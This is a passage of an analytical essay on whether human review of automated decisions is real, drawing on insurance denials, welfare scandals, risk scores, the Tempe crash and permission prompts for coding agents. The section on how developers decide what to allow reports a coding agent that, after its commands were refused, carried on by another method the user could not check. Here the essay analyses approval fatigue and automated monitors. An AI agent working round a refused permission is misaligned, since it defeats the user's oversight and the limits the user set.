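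In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks still left about 99% of its results unchanged, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers trust the software. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided which data the tool could use, and the government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

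### 1.2 seconds per claim

The most revealing record at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, was of the time spent on review. ProPublica, a news organisation, and The Capitol Forum investigated Cigna's PXDX system, which compares a patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it. PXDX uses a simple matching rule rather than advanced AI, but the doctor who signs the denial is in much the same position as the official who signs the claimant's letter.

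Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used PXDX to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

300,000 denials × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours

A proper check of the fruit picker's file would take ten minutes. At that rate, reviewing the same denials would have taken 50,000 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

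The incentives favoured speed. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. In 2014, Cigna staff estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and the company added it.

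Cigna said it was "incorrect" that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. The reviews don't deny care, but when a claim is rejected, the patient is billed for a test they have already had.

The timings rule out any serious reading of the files, but they can't show how many of the denials were wrong. Appeals don't show it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would never be reviewed again. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who did appeal, had to go through an internal review and then an external one before Cigna paid for his $350 blood test. The independent reviewer found the test medically necessary seven months after he had it.

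In a letter to the company, a member of Congress cited figures for a different kind of request, in which patients seek approval before a procedure. ProPublica reported that about 80% of the denials covered by those figures were overturned. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so this doesn't show that 80% of all PXDX denials are wrong. Still, a reversal rate that high would be a good reason for an insurer to check a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

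### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Reviewers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If the software estimates a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

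Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been feeding the software wrong data, with some database queries returning zeros instead of a family's real history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

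*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary of the study that the workers could also look up the correct history in the county's own data systems. If the software had wrongly counted no earlier welfare cases, a worker could find them in the records. She had also heard the call, which the software had no access to. The official with no payslips lacks this epistemic access.

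Despite the fault, most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, so the study is a better test of how workers handle occasional errors than of how they would handle a badly broken system. The benchmark was the score the software should have produced, which could itself be wrong about a child, and the study doesn't establish that the workers' decisions kept more children safe. Unlike the Polish override rate, though, it provides evidence from real cases that reviewers can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

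Giving people discretion doesn't always make decisions fairer. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial or economic disparities. They also cite research on risk scores in criminal courts, where judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. Those overrides contributed to a wider racial gap in imprisonment, so an office that counted them as signs of healthy scepticism would be rewarding decisions that increased the disparity.

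### Judges with and without a risk score

Approval rates include both cases in which a recommendation persuaded the reviewer and cases in which she would have made the same decision without it. Separating the two requires comparable cases in which the reviewer sees no recommendation. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, provided some. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls it the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judicial decisions.

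The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), it uses nine factors, which include age but come mostly from criminal history. It does not use race or gender. A separate set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation that the judge may accept, modify or ignore. Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the assessment. The judge then chose between releasing the person on a signed promise and requiring cash bail. Assignment lasted 30 months, from 2017 to 2019.

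*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares the judges' decisions with and without the assessment. A good decision here means requiring bail from people who would otherwise miss court or reoffend, and releasing people who wouldn't. The assessment's recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, and on their own they were generally worse than those decisions. A judge who often ignored them therefore missed little useful advice.

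Results from one county that used one fairly simple formula can't settle the question for newer systems. The design of such trials can also affect the estimated effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigned some of the Dane County cases to simulated judges to examine how judges' biases could shift that estimate.

### Permission prompts and coding agents

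AI agents leave much denser records because the software can log every approval. Most of the public data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, by default it asked permission before acting. Users could also let it approve its own actions, or they could interrupt it while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

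Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

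Some interruptions do not catch an error. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% occurred because the user had already got enough help. These shares are approximate because Claude itself classified the reasons. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, though most of those turns may have needed no interruption.

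The new and experienced users being compared are also different people. Developers who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, which would make experienced users look more trusting even if nobody's habits had changed. Anthropic gives other possible explanations, including that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the default setting pushed newcomers towards approving each step.

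### The case for an automated check

In August, Anthropic argued that manual approval was failing. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. The two figures measure different things, since a user may reject a plan that only needs a small change. But they suggest that the same people will object when the question is worth their time.

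Many users had stopped answering permission prompts. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without their approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. They worked in a test environment, knew that someone was evaluating them, and didn't know what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, a separate AI system that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

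| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

Having both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone.

The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is some of the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop checking requests closely because they have already approved so many.

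The testers may have been unusually careless, because the code wasn't theirs and nothing they approved could hurt them. But the command was clearly dangerous, and more people would probably have approved a subtler one. Anthropic had reasons to want this result. Fewer prompts let its agents work longer, and it says that business users who adopted the automated check complete about 25% more changes to their code. The post also omits how many safe commands the check blocks by mistake. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% seems too large for these problems to explain.

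The data from real use are less convincing. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both figures also rely on an AI model's grading of the harm.

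On 14 August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic compared the check with manual approval as people currently practise it, which is a low standard. People might answer much more carefully if an agent asked about five risky actions a day, and explained what each could destroy, than if it asked about hundreds of routine ones.

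### How developers decide what to allow

Logs record that someone clicked "allow" but not why. To find out why, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions, most of which allowed more than one answer.

| What survey respondents said | Share |
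|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| They interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |

The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate their diligence. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than the share who said they read the requests carefully.

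In the interviews, developers described how their attention fades. One worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

In the survey, 61.7% of people said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrative control of a computer. But 82.2% were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Much of what looks like carelessness in a log may therefore be a reasonable judgement that a particular mistake would do little harm.

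Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Some newer permission systems learn from a user's past decisions, so a tired developer who clicks "allow" 40 times could lead the system to stop requesting approval.

Refusing permission doesn't always work either. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another method. He couldn't tell whether the new method stayed within the limits he had tried to set. Agents often look for alternatives after a refusal, which is useful when the alternative is harmless. But a reviewer who rejects one command may think she has ruled out the whole approach.

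### What an approval rate of 97% can show

An approval rate depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch, and how many good outputs they reject by mistake:

approval rate = 1 − (error rate × detection rate) − (share of good outputs × share of those rejected)

Suppose 2% of the flags raised by the welfare office's software are wrong, and an official rejects all of those and 1% of the correct ones. Her approval rate is 1 − (0.02 × 1) − (0.98 × 0.01) = 97.0%. In another office, 10% of the flags are wrong, and the official rejects a fifth of those and 1.1% of the correct ones. Her approval rate is 1 − (0.10 × 0.2) − (0.90 × 0.011), which is also 97.0%.

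| Per 1,000 flags, rounded | Office with good software | Office with poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong flags caught | 20 | 20 |
| Good flags rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Flags approved | 970 | 970 |
| Wrong flags approved | 0 | 80 |

In the second office, 80 of every 1,000 claimants lose money by mistake, but a manager who saw only the approval rates would think the two officials were equally good.

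The rate becomes more useful once someone has estimated the error rate independently. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the total number of outputs they reject, so:

detection rate ≤ rejection rate ÷ error rate

If officials reject 3% of flags and an audit finds that 10% are wrong, they are catching at most 30% of the errors. In Poland, clerks changed just under 1% of profiles. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, the clerks' recorded overrides corrected less than a fifth of them. (The 5% is invented, since nobody published an error rate, and clerks may have made other corrections during the interview.)

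The refusal rate limits how many dangerous commands developers could have caught, but this ceiling is useless when dangerous commands are rarer than refusals. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, developers who refuse 30 in 1,000 could be catching every dangerous one or none. Anthropic therefore had to plant dangerous commands to find out how often developers refused them.

Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues mention an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, so the rate seems to have risen to 97%. Users may have grown careless, the agent may have improved, or different people may have been using it. A regulator who set a maximum approval rate would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting good outputs at random. A deployer that has to prove its reviewers make a difference, as Uber had to in Amsterdam, would do better to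 show that they reject wrong outputs much more often than right ones.

### Is oversight decaying or changing form?

Mitchell and colleagues believe that oversight of AI agents is decaying. They point out that the person using an agent has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while it produces information faster than she can read it. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Companies train AI systems on human feedback, so if tired people approve bad actions, later systems may learn that those actions are acceptable.

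Anthropic's more hopeful account is that people are moving from approving steps to monitoring the work and stopping it when necessary. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user is changing from a gate into a switch. The survey gives this some support, since about half of respondents set limits before the agent starts and about half check the result afterwards. At Anthropic, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have intervened less simply because less went wrong.

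There is strong evidence that step-by-step approval has declined. Testers missed more as prompts accumulated, and a third of surveyed practitioners admit to being less careful than they used to be. There is much less evidence that monitoring has made up for this. Interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns as users gained experience, but that doesn't show that users stop harmful runs in time. Testing this would require a set of runs that went wrong and a count of how many the user stopped before the damage was done. Anthropic could collect such data but hasn't published any.

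People also seem to supervise complex tasks less than simple ones. In Anthropic's data from customers who build their own agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. That is probably true, but complex tasks are also the ones in which an early mistake can affect the most later steps.

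In one experiment that Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having an AI model review it. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved most of the actions that went too far.

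Whether monitoring is enough depends largely on whether people can undo mistakes. A developer can test the code and restore yesterday's version, and Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions are irreversible. The company accepts that the shift to monitoring may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The welfare office is a poor place to rely on monitoring, because the fruit picker could miss her rent before anyone noticed the mistake.

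Under Anthropic's new default, most approvals are made by software from Anthropic, which also built the agent, instead of by the user. In the experiment, this check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but it still allowed 116 of the 1,053. When it allows a dangerous command in real work, no user will have clicked "allow", so no user can be blamed for approving it. A forum would have to question Anthropic about the check and the employer about its decision to rely on it.

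## Inquiries and lawsuits after serious harm

Courts, royal commissions and accident investigators can make an organisation explain its decision to rely on software. After serious harm in the four cases below, they have worked out who decided what, or are still trying to.

### Nursing-home patients and nH Predict

In 2019, 85-year-old Frances Walter was recovering from a shattered shoulder in a Wisconsin nursing home. A tool called nH Predict compared her with past patients and estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying, although her medical notes recorded severe pain and she could not dress herself or get to the toilet without help. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reconstructed her case in 2023, in a series reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

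The insurer had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care, and naviHealth ran the tool. Two days before the denial, one of naviHealth's medical directors cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that Walter no longer qualified. The doctor therefore relied at least partly on the prediction. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that Walter was owed thousands of dollars. By then Walter had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

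UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020, so it had no part in Walter's denial. But under its ownership, according to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth's case managers had a 2022 target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days that the algorithm projected. In 2023 the target fell to less than 1%. It applied to each manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay about one extra day between them. One patient who caught pneumonia and stayed five extra days would use up the allowance for 50 such patients.

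Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her partly for missing this target. UnitedHealth replied that the target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to the care of individual patients. It also said that physician medical directors make every decision to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria.

UnitedHealth Group gave more detail in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who the company says don't rely on nH Predict. But the coordinators use the tool to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies.

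Even if all of this is true, the oversight could still be nominal. The coordinators know the patients but had a reason not to ask for more time, because of the target, and the doctors who have the authority may know little about the patient. When staff complained in 2021 that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor told them that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", according to messages that STAT reviewed. A naviHealth manager said the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its doctors to read every document.

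Winning an appeal often gave patients only a few more days of care. Gloria Bent overturned two denials for her husband, Gary, who was recovering from brain surgery. A third came days after her second win, and she lost that appeal. Gary went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with what proved to be bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth said it may issue repeated denials because a patient's circumstances have changed, or because it disagrees with the outside reviewer who decided the appeal.

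### What the UnitedHealth lawsuit can decide

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and their complaint is the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the figure doesn't show the error rate for everyone else.

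Government figures have a similar problem. The US health department's inspector general studied requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024 and published the results in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Insurers denied 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those, according to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association of nursing-home clinicians. That gives a minimum:

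0.18 × 0.95 = 17% of all denials reversed

Nobody appealed the other 82% of denials, so it is unknown whether they would have held up. The figures are also weak evidence about nH Predict, because they cover admission rather than length of stay, and UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for admissions in May 2023. If so, even without this tool, insurers were still issuing many denials that they couldn't defend on appeal.

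In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the lawsuit's seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. As a result, the court cannot decide whether the denials were reasonable. The two surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in patients' insurance documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care.

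Patients can therefore now try to enforce a general assurance that humans make the decisions, but this helps only people with a contract. The fruit picker has no contract with the welfare office, so she would need a statute like the clinician sign-off laws, or a court willing to examine the decision itself.

Patients must normally finish a four-level appeals process before they can sue over Medicare benefits, and none of the patients in this case had. Judge Tunheim waived the requirement. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued new denials to people who won early appeals and paid the few who got close to the end, making it almost impossible to reach a court. The judge had to treat those allegations as true at this stage, so he did not decide whether they were.

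The next ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026), went further into the company's management. A magistrate judge told UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff involved, what its internal AI Review Board had done, and whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgement. She cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. She did not order the company to release the tool's source code or the data behind it. UnitedHealth must also identify the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 patients, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

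In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a defence based on the rule that courts don't second-guess officially filed rates. The patients suing the company had opposed this in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The defence could greatly affect what they receive, because they argue that they overpaid for their insurance. The court also gave them until 14 October to name their experts. It had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, or whether nH Predict had taken the place of doctors.

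### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts without machine learning. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared each fortnight while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the year and used the result to calculate a debt.

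The fruit picker would have been an easy target. Suppose she earned A$13,000 over 13 fortnights of work, then claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly declared no income:

A$13,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$500 per fortnight

The system would have treated her as if she had hidden A$500 every fortnight she was on benefits. Before Robodebt, staff investigated such mismatches and could ask an employer for wage records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to prove, sometimes years later, that they owed nothing.

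The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that the government had legal warnings from the start. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The proposal ministers took to cabinet in 2015 left out that advice and said the scheme needed no new legislation.

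Others could have stopped it later. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and he ruled the same way in four more cases. The department did not appeal to a higher, more public forum. It accepted each ruling for the person concerned but kept sending debt notices to others. In 2018 outside lawyers told the Department of Social Services in draft advice that the practice was unlawful, but the department never had the advice finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a Federal Court case.

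The Commonwealth Ombudsman, a forum in Bovens's sense, also investigated in 2017, but Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, recounts this in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) and adds that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had misled officials preparing the 2015 cabinet submission.

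These findings took a long time. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. It later reversed that decision, and in March 2026 it found that Wilson and Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not, according to its *Operation Myrtleford*. The four included Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission referred no one for criminal charges, Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026) reported.

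Both corruption findings are about misleading other officials. Nobody has faced a criminal penalty for running an unlawful scheme, though the Royal Commission sharply criticised ministers and senior officials. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct, but several had already left, so most penalties could not be applied to them.

SBS reports that the government wrongly took A$721 million from around 400,000 people. One of them, Felicity de Somerville, told Michael West Media that the agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning. The government agreed to refunds in 2020 and settled a class action for another A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Divided equally among 400,000 people, the two settlements come to less than A$1,500 per person before legal costs.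 The Royal Commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefits in advance and checked afterwards whether they qualified. From 2013 its benefits office used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff had to look for problems in the high-risk applications without any explanation of the scores.

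The model caused only part of the harm. Much of the rest came from a fixed rule that officials derived from the benefits law. Parents who couldn't document that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire benefit for the year. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't account for a few hundred euros might have to repay all of it. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. In 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven.

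A reviewer who handled one of these files without error would still have ruined the family, because the rule did not allow a proportionate decision. Senior officials, ministers and the Council of State were among those who could have changed the rule. The Council, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the strict interpretation until October 2019.

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that August. When parents later asked for their files, they received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

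A parliamentary committee held public hearings and published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The committee blamed ministers, officials, the administrative courts and parliament itself. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he remained prime minister. The public prosecutor declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality, but the money only moved from one part of the state to another.

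The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, and many had their debts cancelled. Parents who lost more can claim more, but they have to document their losses, and many have waited years for a decision.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake, which made her a switch in Baum and Laux's sense.

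The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published its report in November 2019. The car used machine learning to recognise objects and followed fixed rules to decide how to respond. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, a rule meant to prevent unnecessary braking delayed its response by another second.

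Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17.

Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking down. Investigators concluded that she was watching a television show on her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been paying attention. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and had been reading work messages. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Uber had a camera pointed at its drivers, but managers seldom checked the footage. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving division, emailed executives and lawyers to warn of frequent collisions and poor driver training, and urged them to restore the second person.

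The safety board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight of testing. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a confidential settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

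The Tempe crash is an obvious example of a moral crumple zone, but Vasquez was not blameless. She had a working brake pedal and a clear view, and Uber's rules forbade using a phone while driving. The objection to her conviction is that nobody else was convicted, although Uber's managers knew that people lose concentration when they monitor reliable machines and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her inattention.

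### The four cases compared

| Case | How the system worked | Who could have stopped the harm | Who was blamed | What victims received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Predictions from past patients' records | Medical directors, and the managers who set targets | Nobody yet, as the lawsuit continues | Back payment for some who won appeals |
| Robodebt | A fixed rule | Ministers and senior officials | Ministers and officials, two of them for corrupt conduct | Refunds and a share of two settlements |
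| Dutch childcare benefits | A machine-learning risk model and a fixed repayment rule | Ministers, senior officials and the highest administrative court | The government, which resigned | At least €30,000 per recognised parent |
| Tempe | Machine-learning recognition and fixed rules for braking | The safety driver, and the managers who designed her job | The safety driver | A confidential settlement for family members |

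Robodebt is the most useful of the four cases for understanding accountability, although its software was the simplest. Anyone could have found the flaw with a calculator, and government lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began, so the people in charge can't claim that the system was too complicated to understand. If a neural network had replaced the arithmetic, officials would have had the same reasons to keep quiet and could have claimed more plausibly that they didn't understand the system.

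Errors caused by fixed rules are also easier to correct. Once the government conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could identify every debt that depended on it. A machine-learning model's errors may have a different cause in each person's case, so one successful appeal may not help the next claimant.

### Targets, complaints and records

The clearest case of a target that penalised disagreement is naviHealth's, which case managers risked missing if they pressed for longer stays, whatever their patients needed. In the two benefit scandals, the pressure applied to whole programmes. The Australian government had budgeted for savings from Robodebt, and the Dutch government expected its extra work against fraud to pay for itself. Officials who admitted that the debts were wrong would have had to explain the shortfall. A target of this kind was not central to the Tempe investigation.

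Complaints failed in a similar way in all four cases. People who noticed the problem could at most correct single instances of it. Carney could cancel a debt, and an outside reviewer could restore Gary Bent's nursing care for a few days, but neither could change the practice that led to the next case. Palmen and Miller warned their superiors about the practice itself, and those superiors had the power to act or at least to pass the warning on. This is a reason to require the accountable owner to answer such warnings in writing, so that an outside forum can later demand the reply.

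We know about all four cases because they ended badly. When a lawyer's memo reaches the minister and the minister cancels a benefits scheme, no royal commission follows, so these cases can't show how often oversight works.

Records also affect who gets the blame. In Tempe, a camera recorded where Vasquez was looking in the seconds before the crash, but investigators had to work out from documents and interviews why she was alone. Dutch parents couldn't tell from their blacked-out files what they had supposedly done wrong. Patients rarely see nH Predict's report, and Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents them in Wisconsin, told STAT that she often finds it only after filing a legal complaint. Even a complete set of Walter's papers wouldn't prove what her insurer would have decided without the 16.6-day estimate.

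The welfare office should therefore record decisions about caseloads, targets and legal advice, and who made them, as carefully as it records each review. Otherwise an inquiry will have far more evidence about the official than about her managers.

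## Cases in which affected people and workers took part

Frances Walter, the Robodebt claimants and the Dutch parents got a hearing only after they had lost money. Some organisations have asked affected people or workers for their views earlier, a few of them because they had to.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019, as the childcare benefits scandal was coming to light, Amsterdam began building software to screen welfare applications. Until then, a caseworker had read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes unannounced. Investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which presents a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

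The new model, Smart Check, would eventually replace the caseworker's first look. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more faulty applications among those it did investigate. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The city took unusual care over the design. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each factor affects a score. The model used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender and nationality. The team trained it on 3,400 past investigations and tested it for bias. They also consulted the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, and both approved.

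Amsterdam's Participation Council, a standing body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city on work and income. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years into the project. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the city should stop the project. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to use everyone's personal data. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control over such algorithms.

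The team removed age and some other factors, then carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported the project because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the group had distrusted the plan from the start.

### Testing Smart Check for bias

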